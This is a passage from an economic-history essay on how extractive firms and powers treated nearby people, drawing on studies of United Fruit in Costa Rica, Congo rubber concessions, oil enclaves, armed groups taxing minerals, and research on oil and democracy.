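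Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten also tried to test directly whether competition for workers drove the spending. Because the company's spending records were too coarse to compare districts, they looked at later poverty instead. Company districts closer to good coffee land, where workers had better alternatives in 1973, were less poor in 2000 and 2011. A rise of one percentage point in the index of outside opportunities was associated with a fall of 2.8 points in the chance of being poor. The economists call this a "heroic calculation" and treat it as suggestive, which seems right. Costa Rica's best-known coffee land lies in the highlands around the capital, and a district near the capital may prosper for many reasons unrelated to the company's past spending. The company's own reports are better evidence of why it spent the money.

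### A single employer whose workers can leave

A monopsony is a market with a single dominant buyer. In a labour market, that buyer is an employer with no serious local rival, which can pay less than a competitive employer because workers who object have nowhere nearby to go. United Fruit was the only employer on its land, but it employed less than 5 percent of Costa Rica's labour force on average between 1912 and 1931, and its workers could leave the region, which would have limited its ability to pay badly and provide little.

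In Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten's model, each generation of workers chooses where to live based on wages, prices, local services, the cost of moving and personal taste. The company chooses how many workers it wants and attracts them with higher wages or with services such as clinics and schools, which wear out slowly and also make workers more productive. A company that offers little soon loses its workers when moving is easy, but it can cut both wages and services when moving is hard, because most workers will stay regardless.

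The model implies that the company raised the country's overall welfare by 2.9 percent, given the worker mobility estimated from Costa Rican data. If workers had been half as mobile, the company would have lowered welfare by 6 percent. If nobody had been able to move, it could in principle have paid nothing for labour.

The model also compares the monopsonist with a region where many employers compete. The monopsonist pays lower wages than the competing employers but provides more services, which make up much of its workers' compensation. This is plausible, since a firm that employs everyone in a place gets the whole benefit of a healthier workforce. In the model, the country as a whole is better off with the monopsonist than with competition, but only if schools and hospitals are assumed to raise productivity. These percentages come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions, so they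 are less reliable than the gap at the boundary. The published article keeps the main conclusion that the firm invests more when workers are more mobile.

### What was particular to Costa Rica

Workers' freedom to leave made United Fruit generous, but an employer can also try to stop workers from leaving. According to Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten, the company didn't do this in Costa Rica partly because the country's democratic institutions were strong for the region. Many of the Costa Rican elite grew coffee and needed pickers at harvest time, so they had reason to keep workers free to move. Politicians competing for votes also had reason to protect banana workers.

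In Colombia, by contrast, armed forces prevented United Fruit's workers from forming unions or leaving the plantations around Santa Marta and Ciénaga. Those cities are now among the poorest in the country. The difference fits the argument about mobility, although nobody has made as careful a comparison in Colombia as in Costa Rica.

Even within Costa Rica, the findings cover only the Caribbean side and begin in 1973, more than seventy years after the company arrived. *Proceso productivo y control del trabajo en las plantaciones bananeras*, by Hernández Rodríguez and Cerdas Albertazzi, traces several forms of control over labour on the Pacific side between 1938 and 1970, and the resistance and protest they provoked. Such control and protest are compatible with a lower poverty rate, since people may have disliked how the company treated them and still have lived in better houses than their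 neighbours.

The Caribbean coast was empty, but a company that arrives in a populated valley may take people's land before it offers them jobs, and a comparison with neighbouring villages would have to count that loss. Such a comparison also cannot detect harm that falls equally on both sides of a boundary, such as damage to national politics. This damage could account for most of the harm in Guatemala, where United Fruit's quarrel with the government preceded a coup in 1954.

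### Rubber and force in the Congo Free State

The Congo Free State was the personal colony of King Leopold II of Belgium from 1885 to 1908. In 1892, shortly after the invention of the pneumatic tyre sharply increased demand for rubber, the colony granted two large areas of the northern forest to the companies Abir and Anversoise. Leopold held most of the shares in both. In *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, Lowes and Montero (2021) describe how the companies collected rubber and measure the consequences a century later.

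One or two European agents ran each collecting post. They took a census of the men in the surrounding villages and set each man a quota of about four kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks. The companies treated this quota as a tax. If taxing people counts as governing them, the companies governed these villages and were closer to chartered companies than to ordinary enclaves. The rubber came from a delicate forest vine, and collecting it took longer as the nearby vines ran out. Men around Baringa spent about ten days out of every fourteen in the forest. The villages also had to supply the posts with food.

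Each new post had roughly 25 to 80 guards with rifles, and another 65 to 100 guards lived in the villages with simpler guns. The companies recruited them from other parts of the Congo so they would be more willing to use violence. If a man missed his quota, guards might whip him, imprison him, hold his family hostage or kill him. The guards had to present a human hand for every bullet they used, to show they had not wasted ammunition. When villagers resisted, the companies could call on the colony's army.

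The companies also used the chiefs, and might imprison one whose village fell short. Records show 44 chiefs imprisoned around a single post in July 1902. The companies killed or replaced chiefs who would not cooperate. In each village a head guard, the *kapita*, humiliated the elders and took over some of their work, such as settling disputes. Village headmen in the northern Congo had no power comparable to that of the Bakhtiari khans, who had been able to haggle over shares and fees because Anglo-Persian could not replace them. Lowes and Montero mention anecdotal evidence that more centralised societies further south resisted the concession companies better.

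It was hard to leave. The companies used their censuses to keep people in their villages and held chiefs responsible for the quotas of men who had gone. The rivers used for transport were also company territory. Some people must have escaped anyway, but no surviving data show how many.

Rubber collecting and banana growing both needed a great deal of labour, but rubber required almost no investment because villagers needed no training and the rivers made roads unnecessary. The rubber companies had contracts for 30 and 50 years, which might have encouraged them to preserve the vines and the people. But they paid their agents by output, and they faced future competition from plantations in Asia and South America. By 1905 the rubber in the region was nearly exhausted, and the companies left the following year. This short horizon may explain some of the brutality that would otherwise be attributed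 to workers' immobility. The king was both ruler and majority shareholder, which probably made matters worse because no local government had an interest in restraining the companies.

Historians estimate that about ten million people, roughly half the population of the whole Congo, died between 1880 and 1920. This rough figure includes deaths from famine and disease. Belgium took over the colony in 1908 and declared a break with Leopold's methods. *After Red Rubber*, which examines incidents in the Aruwimi District between 1908 and 1914, adds evidence that the violence continued under the new government.

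### What the rubber companies left behind

Europeans knew little of the interior when the colony granted the two concessions, so the contracts defined them by river basins. This gave Lowes and Montero another boundary to study. They first checked that the land, the disease environment and, as far as is known, earlier societies were similar on both sides. They then used health surveys from 2007 and 2014 covering people within 100 kilometres of the boundary.

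People just inside the former concessions have about 1.4 fewer years of education than people just outside, in an area where the average is about five, and are about 26 percent less wealthy. Women and children there also rank about nine percentile points lower in height for their age. Because river basins may differ from their surroundings for natural reasons, the economists ran the same comparison at the Congo's other major basins, and most showed smaller effects. They could not rule out that the most capable people fled during the rubber years, but calculated that such flight would need to have been very common to explain the whole gap.

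The concessions lasted only 14 years, but their effects persist. To find out why, Lowes and Montero surveyed 520 people in 2015 in Gemena, a town near the old concession boundary. Colonial administrators had created the town after the rubber period, and most residents could name their family's village of origin. Chiefs in villages inside the former concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, and more likely to have inherited office. They also took responsibility for fewer public tasks, such as maintaining roads and schools or settling disputes. A plausible explanation is that the companies installed compliant chiefs whose families went on ruling.

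People whose families came from the former concessions reported more trust in others, felt closer to them and were keener on sharing income. The economists had expected the violence to leave people less trusting, as earlier research had found for the slave trade. Perhaps villagers who could not rely on their chiefs learned to rely on each other. The trust result holds for villages within 100 kilometres of the boundary but is statistically uncertain for those closer to it, where the comparison is more exact.

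In experiments with real money, people from the former concessions gave away no more of their own money than others did. When they could take money that another player had earned, they took a larger share. Lowes and Montero interpret this as support for redistribution, but it might equally reflect weaker respect for other people's earnings.

First-generation migrants to Gemena from the former concessions had less education and income than those from outside the concessions. This gap had disappeared among migrants' descendants, although the attitudes to sharing remained. This suggests that the damage lies mainly in the villages and how they are run. The measured gap probably understates the harm, because people outside the two concessions also suffered colonial violence.

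Forced labour does not always leave a region poorer than its neighbours. Broadstreet's *Colonial Era Concessions and Present Day Development* compares the Congo with Java, where the Dutch forced peasants to grow sugar cane from the 1830s to the 1870s. People who live near the sites of the system's 94 sugar factories today consume more and are more likely to work in manufacturing. But households are still poorer in the parts of Peru where Spain forced villages to send a seventh of their men to the mines. Workers' freedom to leave may therefore explain how a company treated them better than it explains how their descendants fared, which also depends on whether anyone built something that remained useful.

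### Copper towns and offshore oil

Growing bananas and collecting wild rubber both required many workers. Ferguson, in *Seeing Like an Oil Company* (2005), compares two African industries whose labor needs differ sharply. Copper mining in Zambia needed a large settled workforce, and the companies built towns for about a hundred thousand workers. Besides housing, schools and hospitals, they provided cinemas, sports clubs, social workers and classes to turn miners' wives into "modern mothers". Ferguson accepts that the companies exploited their workers, but mining there also involved a broad social project.

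The miners became skilled, well paid and politically powerful. After independence in 1964, the government needed the support of the mining towns and could not ignore the miners' union, and urban wages rose sharply. Because the companies needed their labour, workers were able to bargain for more than the companies might otherwise have offered. Copper went into decline in the mid-1970s. Advocates of privatisation later blamed the decline on "inefficiencies", which included much of what older workers remembered as gains, such as high wages, good services and strong unions.

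Angola's oil industry produced about a million barrels a day in the early 2000s and paid the government about $5 billion a year, yet the country ranked 161st of 173 on the United Nations Human Development Index. Nearly all the oil came from offshore. The companies imported almost all their equipment and used foreign crews on short contracts for skilled work. These workers lived in Malongo, a gated compound in Cabinda province that was still ringed with landmines from the civil war. They travelled between the compound and the airport by helicopter, passing over the town.

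The companies could work like this because they did not need a healthy, educated or even peaceful population nearby. Ferguson cites a study of foreign investment in Africa from 1994 to 1996 in which the five leading recipients were all in the riskiest category, with Angola at the top. Dick Cheney, then head of the oil services firm Halliburton, said "You've got to go where the oil is" when asked about political instability in 1998.

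Ferguson generalizes broadly, and the two cases differ in more than their labour needs. The copper towns grew up under colonial rule and then under a government that owned 51 percent of the mines, while the Angolan compound belongs to a period of civil war and weak states. A better test would follow one industry as its need for labour changed, and mining comes close to providing one. Ferguson observes that as mines become more technically sophisticated and isolated, they increasingly resemble oil operations, and companies supply their own security along with other services. The mines of northern Chile have moved in the same direction without a war, and their workers now stay in camps and go home to other towns.

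### Oil compounds in Equatorial Guinea

The anthropologist Hannah Appel spent fourteen months studying American oil companies and the people around them in Equatorial Guinea, a small, authoritarian state in central Africa. *The Licit Life of Capitalism* (Appel 2019) begins with a trip to a rig. A company bus collected the passengers, and the driver took their passes to record electronically that each had left the compound. They went to the company's private wing of the airport, watched a safety film and flew out over the sea. The field produced 100,000 barrels a day. A floating vessel stored the oil, and every ten days a tanker took away a million barrels without coming near a port.

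Appel argues that it takes constant work to make the oil industry in Equatorial Guinea seem unconnected to the country, as it did from a helicopter. Two of the passengers on that flight were Equatoguinean men, and the bus driver that morning was Equatoguinean too. The industry depends on manual and domestic labour, and on political work with the government. When American companies found oil in the mid-1990s, the regime was close to collapse and would accept almost any condition in exchange for support. Managers spent much of their time trying to keep production separate from local life, which they justified by citing contracts and market rules.

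This account qualifies Ferguson's picture without overturning it. Even offshore oil requires some local workers and a government willing to sign an agreement. But the companies need few local workers, and they need the government's consent more than the population's. They still govern closely inside their fenced sites, where they record who comes and goes, but they have much less reason to raise a whole community of workers' children, as United Fruit did.

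### When a firm needs almost nobody

Companies that needed more local labour generally involved themselves more in local people's lives. The banana and rubber companies depended on large numbers of local people and were deeply involved in their lives; the banana companies provided schools, while the rubber companies took hostages. Zambian copper mining also needed a large workforce and produced whole towns. Offshore oil companies need few local people and mostly keep away from them. Fully automated extraction would continue this pattern, with even less need for local people and even less involvement in their lives.

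The order is a less reliable forecast of how people will fare. A company that no longer needs workers loses a reason to force anyone to work, which would have been an enormous gain in the Congo. It also loses a reason to build clinics, and people can no longer bargain by withholding their labour. They may still block a road or damage a pipeline, so a company may pay for some local goodwill, as the oil companies in Turkana did when they found they needed local consent. But such payments go to whoever can cause trouble, and the company has no particular reason to provide them as schools.

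A company may also want local people removed from their land. Ferguson describes oil concessions in Sudan that sellers advertised as uninhabited after paramilitaries had driven the inhabitants off. Those people lived above the oil and had no value as workers. A firm may need the land people live on even if it doesn't need their labour, and the fewer local workers it needs, the less it loses by removing them. Offshore fields avoid this conflict because nobody lives there.

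## When it pays to govern the people around a resource

Most oil and ore on land lies near people, so a power strong enough to seize it has to decide whether to govern them too. One way to analyze the choice is to compare the yearly profit from each option. Let V be the value of a year's output minus the cost of extracting it. Under a concession, the power pays local rulers p and spends g on guards and services at the site, which leaves V − p − g. If it rules the territory itself, it stops paying the local rulers and collects T in taxes, but it spends C on subduing and administering the country, including the site. That leaves V + T − C.

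Ruling is more profitable only if T + p + g is greater than C. V appears in both options and cancels out, so a rich oilfield is a better reason to annex a country than a poor one only if its richness changes one of the other terms. It often does, because local rulers who see large profits ask for more of them.

C includes the cost of the war of conquest as well as the yearly cost of officials and garrisons. Comparing the war's cost with yearly income requires spreading it over the years the power expects to stay, so conquest looks worse to a power that expects to leave soon.

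### An invented example

The figures below are invented, although the first payment to local rulers is based on the 16 percent of profits that D'Arcy promised the Persian government. Suppose the resource is worth 100 a year, guarding and servicing the site costs 5, taxing the population would raise 20, and ruling the country would cost 60.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
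| Concession on the original terms | 100 − 16 − 5 | 79 |
| Ruling the country | 100 + 20 − 60 | 60 |
| Concession after rulers raise their price to 50 | 100 − 50 − 5 | 45 |
| Concession from a cheaper ruler whom the power installs | 100 − 25 − 5 − 5 | 65 |

The original concession easily beats ruling. Ruling becomes better once local rulers charge more than 35 a year. It would pay for any field worth more than 70 a year if they always took half the value of the resource, or more than about 219 a year if they always took 16 percent.

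The last row assumes that the new ruler accepts 25 and that intervening costs another 5 a year. Intervening is worse than the original concession but better than ruling or the expensive concession, and it stays better than ruling until the cost of intervention reaches 10. The coups in Iran and Guatemala in the 1950s attempted something like this.

Local rulers can work out these figures too. If they know the power could replace them on these terms, they have good reason to charge no more than 30, the price at which the power would gain nothing by removing them. The threat of a coup can therefore keep a concession cheap without a coup, so a long and peaceful concession is poor evidence that the stronger party showed restraint.

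The example also treats a firm and the state behind it as one party. In practice, the firm's shareholders receive most of the profit from the resource, while taxpayers at home pay for any conquest. A firm may therefore want an annexation that would cost its country more than it gains. Anglo-Persian was unusual after 1914, when the British government became its majority owner and had a direct interest in both the profits and the costs.

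### Olson's stationary bandit

The tax a population can yield depends on how much it produces beyond its own needs. Olson (1993) observes in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* that hunter-gatherers had little reason to subjugate each other, because captives could not produce enough surplus to justify guarding them. Farming allowed larger populations and larger surpluses, which made ruling other people worthwhile.

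Olson got his theory of how such rulers behave from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed people and put down bandits, including the army of a roving bandit called White Wolf, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. A roving bandit takes whatever he can carry, since anything he leaves may go to the next bandit. People who expect to lose everything produce very little. A stationary bandit is a ruler who stays in one place and collects more over time by limiting his theft so that people keep producing. He also gains by keeping other thieves out, preventing the murder of taxpayers, and paying for public goods that raise taxable income enough to cover their cost to him.

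Olson calls the ruler's stake in the whole society an encompassing interest. A ruler who receives a third of any increase in national income gains from spending another dollar on public goods only if it raises national income by more than three dollars. He will neglect a project that returns two dollars for each dollar spent, though the country would benefit from it. A ruler with a 1 percent stake would need a return of more than a hundred dollars.

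By this reasoning, a firm that takes no share of the income of people outside its enclave has no financial reason to provide them with public goods, unless it uses those goods itself. It does have a reason to look after workers whose health affects its output, as United Fruit did in Costa Rica. But the firm also lacks a ruler's motive for taking outsiders' income. Olson's ruler raises taxes until a further increase would reduce what he collects, and Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. People outside the enclave could be better or worse off than that ruler's subjects, depending on who else is around.

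The ruler's restraint depends on how long he expects to rule. If he expects only a year, he gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that year. The Congo rubber companies had a similarly short horizon because their vines were running out.

### How armed groups taxed coltan and gold

The Congolese government lost direct control of large parts of the country's east in the 1990s. Militias, rebels with foreign ties and members of the national army have since taxed and administered many places there, usually illegally. In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2020) studied what led them to do this by comparing two minerals, one much easier for miners to hide than the other.

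Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky. A miner may produce up to 50 kilograms in a day, and porters carry it in sacks along paths where armed men can stop them and charge a toll. A gold miner produces at most about ten grams a day, and miners sometimes hide the gold by swallowing it.

The prices of coltan and gold rose sharply for reasons that had little to do with Congo. In 2000, Sony's announcement of the PlayStation 2 set off a rush that raised the price of coltan from $90 to $590 a kilogram before it collapsed at the end of the year. Gold rose steeply after 2006 as investors looked for a safe asset, and by 2012 it cost up to six times as much as before.

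Nobody had kept statistics on who ruled these villages, so ten surveyors reconstructed the history of 239 villages and their 411 mines for every year from 1995 to 2013 (Sánchez de la Sierra 2018, accepted manuscript). They spent a week in each village, interviewed six to eight households in private, and checked the results against a history compiled by village elders and people in the mining trade. The analysis compares how places with coltan, gold or neither changed as prices moved. It uses US prices because armed groups could have affected local ones.

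When the price of coltan rose to about 2.7 times its earlier level (one unit on the logarithmic scale used in the estimates), an armed group became 7 percentage points more likely to hold a monopoly of force at a coltan mine, and 6 points more likely to tax the ore as it left. The effect was concentrated near airstrips, from which traders could fly the ore out. Armed control did not clearly increase in the villages where the miners' families lived, which were on average ten hours' walk from the mines.

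Gold had its main effect in the villages. The same proportional rise in its price made an armed group 12 percentage points more likely to control a village near gold mines, 7 points more likely to tax its food market and 7 points more likely to run a tax administration there. Groups also seem to have sold more permits to work in the mines, though the evidence is weaker. They could not easily tax the gold itself, so they taxed the miners and their spending.

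When coltan prices rose, by contrast, armed groups became about 5 points less likely to run a tax administration in the villages and about 5 points less likely to run courts. Sánchez de la Sierra suggests that they moved their limited resources to the more profitable work of taxing ore.

This result may be the most useful one for understanding the choice between an enclave and a colony. Oil in a pipeline is much more like coltan than gold, because whoever controls the pipe or the port can take most of its value without taxing anyone nearby. Miners can hide gold, so an armed group has to get much of its revenue by taxing people, and to do that it needs to know who they are and what they buy. Coltan is not an exact parallel to an oil enclave, since coltan mining employed many local people and armed groups often protected the miners. The histories also rest on memory, in some cases of events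 well over a decade earlier.

The study gives more mixed support to the idea that people benefit when a bandit settles down. It uses an index of household welfare based on cattle purchases, weddings and migration into the village. Militia control was associated with a rise of 0.24 standard deviations in this index, and army control with a rise of 0.32. Control by groups from outside the area, many of them tied to foreign ethnic interests, had no clear effect. A second estimate, based on a 2003 peace agreement that led many groups to withdraw, also found a gain from militias but no reliable gain from outside groups.

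Yet the outside groups also had a stake in the villages. They levied a poll tax in 80 percent of the years they controlled a village, and ran a tax administration in 68 percent. Sánchez de la Sierra attributes the difference to militias and the army caring more about the population. This may be right, but the gains under militias came mainly from regional ones, which households regarded as legitimate in only 20 percent of cases, against 17 percent for outside groups. Living off people's taxes was not enough to make a ruler good for them. This matters for concessions because a foreign power that took over a country would probably resemble the outside groups more than the militias.

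There is better evidence for Olson's claim about time. By 2009, rebels were taxing, administering and protecting various remote villages in eastern Congo. A military operation then made it impossible for them to collect taxes there. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, by Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, finds that this encouraged them to plunder the villages instead. The same rebels became more violent when they lost their future income, as Olson's theory would predict. An earlier version of the study, *On the Ends of the State*, concludes that armed groups refrain from arbitrary theft if, and only if, their hold on the right to steal is secure for a long time, but one operation in one region cannot establish so general a rule.

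### Rival powers and the value of a conquered field

Frieden (1994), in *International investment and colonial control*, argues that colonial rule was more likely around mines and plantations than around foreign factories, even though concessions are often cheaper than ruling. A government that seizes a mine can keep selling the ore, but a car plant is worth much less without the parent company. In data that Frieden cites, 59 percent of expropriations by the most selective governments were in extractive industries. In the comparison above, a mine's owner has more reason to fear that p will rise, and ruling removes that danger.

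The legal scholar Jason Yackee disputes Frieden's explanation in an abstract posted on Legal History Blog (2022). He argues that investors in French Africa did not fear expropriation, and that material conditions, economic ideas and French policy better explain the pattern of investment. This is a serious objection, but it covers only one empire. Even if Frieden is right that raw materials attracted colonial rule more often than factories did, most concessions may still never have led to it.

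A concession can be lost to a rival power that takes the territory first, as well as to expropriation. In the invented example, suppose that a rival's takeover would make the concession worthless and that ruling the country would prevent it. Ruling is then worth more than the original concession if the probability of a takeover exceeds about 24 percent. A government facing this threat may annex land that it would otherwise have left alone.

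Rivals can also make annexation riskier. Britain could hardly have annexed Iran before the First World War without a crisis with Russia. Political scientist Emily Meierding, writing in Lawfare, points out that other countries respond to oil seizures with diplomatic censure, sanctions and even military force, as they did after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990.

The comparison also assumes that the field is worth as much after a conquest as before, and Meierding gives reasons to doubt this. In Good Authority, she writes that the costs of invasion, occupation, international reaction and investment discourage wars for oil. Invasion can damage the wells, and conquest can scare off the foreign companies that many countries need to finance and run them. In the invented example, ruling beats the concession by 15 when rulers charge 50, so a 15 percent fall in the value of the field would wipe out the advantage.

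The cost of conquest also depends on what the conqueror could have done with the same people and machines. Coe and Markowitz (2021), in *Crude Calculations*, point out that a more productive country needs fewer of them to win a war but gives up more by taking each one from civilian work. Which effect is larger depends on whether innovation has improved weapons or civilian production more, and since at least 1950 most investment in innovation has been civilian. Using the costs of comparable wars, they estimate the profit that the United States and Iraq could each make by conquering the Persian Gulf's oil and gas. They conclude that higher productivity now makes conquest generally unprofitable for rich countries. By the same reasoning, conquest could become more profitable for a country as it advanced if its innovations were mainly military.

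### Voters, prestige and bad forecasts

Taxpayers at home pay for an occupation and may object. After a revolt in Iraq in 1920, British newspapers and members of parliament attacked the cost of holding the country. The next year Britain installed an Arab king, Faisal, and kept its influence through advisers and air bases. But voters can also favour annexation if they are proud of an empire or don't notice what it costs them.

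Rulers may want territory for reasons that have little to do with income. Olson thought that most of the harm autocrats do to society came from their desire for military power, international prestige and larger domains, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that rulers only maximise revenue. The economist Tyler Cowen raises this problem in *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), citing Stalin and Mao as stationary bandits who did not behave like profit-maximisers. Prestige could be added to the comparison as another benefit of ruling, but nobody can measure it beforehand, and adding it afterwards would let the comparison explain any annexation.

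Decision-makers can also get the figures wrong. When local rulers charge 50, ruling is the better option at an expected cost of 60, but it becomes the worse one if the true cost exceeds 75, an overrun of 25 percent. Governments going to war often make larger errors, and they cannot easily reverse the decision. Britain's occupation of Egypt was supposed to be brief, but its last troops did not leave until 1956.

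## What concessions did to the surrounding society

When a foreign power pays local rulers, their people remain under the same government, but the payments may change how that government treats them. A mine can also ruin the land and water of people who never work there and receive almost none of the money.

### Rulers who do not need taxpayers

A rentier state gets its income mainly from resource payments from abroad, so it depends little on taxing its people. The idea goes back to a 1970 essay on Iran by the economist Hossein Mahdavy, which *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner, 2021) summarises. Mahdavy counted only payments that foreigners made directly to the state. Oil fitted this definition well because its production had few links to the rest of Iran's economy, much as Singer had observed two decades earlier.

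Most of the essay dealt with industry and growth, but it ended by briefly arguing that a government able to expand without taxing its citizens becomes independent of them and has more money to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers summed up this argument as "no representation without taxation", a reversal of the American colonists' slogan.

A ruler who relies on taxes has to get money from people who can hide it, produce less or demand a say in how he spends it. Oil income lets him cut taxes, which removes one common reason for people to demand a say. He can also spend more on services and government jobs to reduce opposition, and pay the army to suppress what remains.

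*The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi 1987) treats the rent's foreign origin as crucial. Domestic rent cannot last without a vigorous domestic economy, so a ruler who lives on it still has some of the interest in other people's output that Olson ascribed to the stationary bandit, while a ruler who lives on foreign royalties has much less.

The theory predicts that people will lose political influence, which is different from becoming poor. In the research review *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) has little doubt that Saudi Arabia is far richer than it would have been without oil. The effect is less obvious in a country with more moderate oil wealth, such as Nigeria.

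Some direct evidence links taxation to political demands. Ross describes a field experiment by Laura Paler with 1,863 villagers in the Blora district of Indonesia. A taxation treatment led villagers to monitor public officials more, while a windfall treatment did not. In surveys in 15 African countries, where resource rents rose, people thought the state enforced taxes less strictly and showed less demand for democratic government. Comparisons between countries also support the tax mechanism, but these correlations are fragile, perhaps because governments hide or misreport so much of their resource income.

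### Whether oil keeps autocrats in power

Ross compares 104 countries that began under authoritarian rule, either in 1960 or at independence if that came later. Those with higher average oil income per person generally spent a smaller share of the years up to 2008 as democracies. No country with more oil and gas income than Mexico successfully became democratic in that period.

Other researchers have reached the same result with more sophisticated methods, and an analysis that pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. Other minerals show no consistent link with autocracy, and farm products seldom do political damage in these data. The rentier argument therefore can't simply be applied to United Fruit's bananas or to copper.

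In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo doubted that oil was the cause of authoritarianism, because countries with oil may differ from others in lasting ways that also affect how they are governed. Saudi Arabia and Portugal, for example, differ in much besides oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore assembled data going back to 1800 and compared each country with its own past to see whether it became less democratic as its resource income rose.

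Resource income mostly did not make countries less democratic. Among 53 countries that relied on resources, Haber and Menaldo found a pattern consistent with a resource curse in only eight. In 19, resource income and democracy rose together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Statistical models covering 163 countries also showed no sign of a curse.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis on the same data and raised two objections. One is that comparing an oil state with itself over time cannot show what would have happened there without oil. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but the rest of the world became much more so.

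The other objection is that the effect of oil changed. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries with little or no oil did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of the larger producers. When Andersen and Ross changed Haber and Menaldo's model to let the effect of oil differ before and after about 1980, they found that oil held back democracy in the later period.

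Until the late 1960s, a handful of international firms kept most of the rent from oil outside the West. In the 1970s, host governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and by one estimate their share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. The extra revenue may have allowed rulers to resist the wave of democratisation that followed in the 1980s and 1990s.

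Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove this explanation without better data on nationalisation, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the date chosen for the break. In one of their models, a large rise in oil income, about $2,600 per person, lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if the break comes in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it comes in 1984. But the effect appears after the late 1970s under several different methods, so the choice of date is unlikely to explain it.

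The concessions may have done less than the nationalisations that ended them to entrench national autocrats. A government with 16 percent of the profits, as Iran had under the D'Arcy terms, could not buy the support of a whole country. The early period is a weak test of this, though, because as late as 1949 only four countries produced at least $100 worth of oil per person at 2007 prices. National data also miss the effect of payments to local rulers such as the Bakhtiari khans.

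### Falling production and Brazilian royalties

If oil income protects autocrats, losing it should weaken them. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) covers 36 countries whose oil production per person peaked between 1960 and 2019 and then fell for at least ten years. It tracks an index of electoral democracy in each country from ten years before the peak to twenty years after, and measures changes against the average trend among these producers.

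Before the peak, the countries' scores moved in line with that trend. They then began to climb, and 15 years after the peak they were about nine percentage points higher relative to the trend. The rise was about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980 and about eight points, though statistically uncertain, in those that peaked earlier. This pattern fits the argument about who received the rent.

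Other changes came in roughly the order rentier theory predicts. In the 27 countries with data, government revenue started to fall a year after the peak and was down by about 10 percent of national income after ten years. Protests for democracy increased and elections became more competitive. State violence did not change at first and fell about a decade later.

The main doubt is whether other events in the peak years explain the result. A revolution or the collapse of a regime can cause a fall in oil production as well as result from one, and a sudden upheaval would not show in the years before the peak. Andersen and colleagues consider such coincidences unlikely, and removing any single country changes the result little. Even after their peaks, these countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

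*Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) examines elected mayors in about 950 Brazilian municipalities. A 1997 law shares out offshore oil royalties by a formula based on location, population and the oil price, none of which mayors control. The wells are far out at sea and depend on a single port city near Rio de Janeiro, so they affect most coastal towns only through the royalties. This makes Brazil an unusually good place to study the effects of an enclave's payments separately from those of the enclave itself.

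The royalties helped incumbents win re-election, but mainly in municipalities with weak institutions. Mayors there hired more public employees and spent more on administration and campaigns, and turnout rose. Bhavnani and colleagues expected no such advantage where legislatures, courts and auditors could catch misuse of the money. The study is strong evidence that rulers can turn outside money into political support. It can't show how a dictator would use the same money, because all these mayors faced elections in a national democracy.

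### The small Gulf monarchies

Smith and Waldner accept that oil affects politics but think that the appearance of a general oil curse comes mostly from the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Since the early 1980s, Latin American oil producers have become democratic, while African and Southeast Asian producers have moved both toward and away from democracy. Smith and Waldner argue that the small states on the eastern side of the peninsula distort the figures through survivorship bias, because the data include only the states that survived, and they no longer find a curse after correcting for this.

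The history of Brunei, a small oil-rich sultanate on Borneo, shows how such a bias could arise. *Colonial origins of the resource curse* traces how oil and indirect British rule together affected the creation of a separate state there, and how this contributed to its long autocracy. Without oil, Brunei might have become a province of a larger country, and no dataset would then count it as a country that failed to democratise. Sheikh Khazal's territory might have become another small monarchy if Britain had backed him against Reza Khan.

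This criticism weakens the claim that oil stops countries from democratising, but it hardly shows that foreign payments leave societies unaffected. If oil money and foreign protection kept some rulers' states in existence, their effect on the people living there was larger than a change in a democracy score, but it happened before most of the statistics begin.

Researchers still disagree about how general the political resource curse is. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll (2026) studied Guyana, a new offshore oil producer that seemed likely to suffer from it. They attribute the recent weakening of Guyana's democracy to ethnic polarisation and winner-take-all elections rather than oil. But in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, they accept substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule, even though scholars have not agreed that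 a curse exists.

Oil income that reaches the government has probably helped existing autocrats stay in power, at least since about 1980. There is much less reason to think that it turns democracies into autocracies. Equatorial Guinea's regime was near collapse when American companies found oil, and three decades later the country still had the same ruler.

### The Panguna mine on Bougainville

Bougainville is an island in the east of Papua New Guinea. In the 1960s, when Australia still administered the territory, an Australian subsidiary of the company now called Rio Tinto found a huge copper deposit at Panguna, in the island's mountains. Under colonial law the minerals belonged to the state, but by local custom whoever owned the land owned what lay beneath it. The administration signed an agreement with the company in 1967. Two years later, riot police used batons and tear gas against villagers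 resisting the loss of land near the planned port.

The mine opened in 1972, three years before Papua New Guinea became independent, and for most of its life it earned over 40 percent of the country's export income. The national government held about a fifth of the shares. It received roughly 60 percent of the money the mine paid out in taxes, dividends, royalties and compensation, and the other shareholders received about a third. The provincial government got around 4 percent, and landowners got little more than 1 percent.

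The landowners and their neighbours bore most of the damage. The company moved whole villages to make room for the pit and its waste. It discharged tailings, the ground-up rock left after processing, into a river system that carried them to the coast. The tailings and waste rock together came to more than a billion tonnes. Silt spread over gardens and forest beside the rivers, and the fish largely disappeared. The mine also brought in thousands of workers from other parts of the country and from abroad, and many Bougainvilleans resented them.

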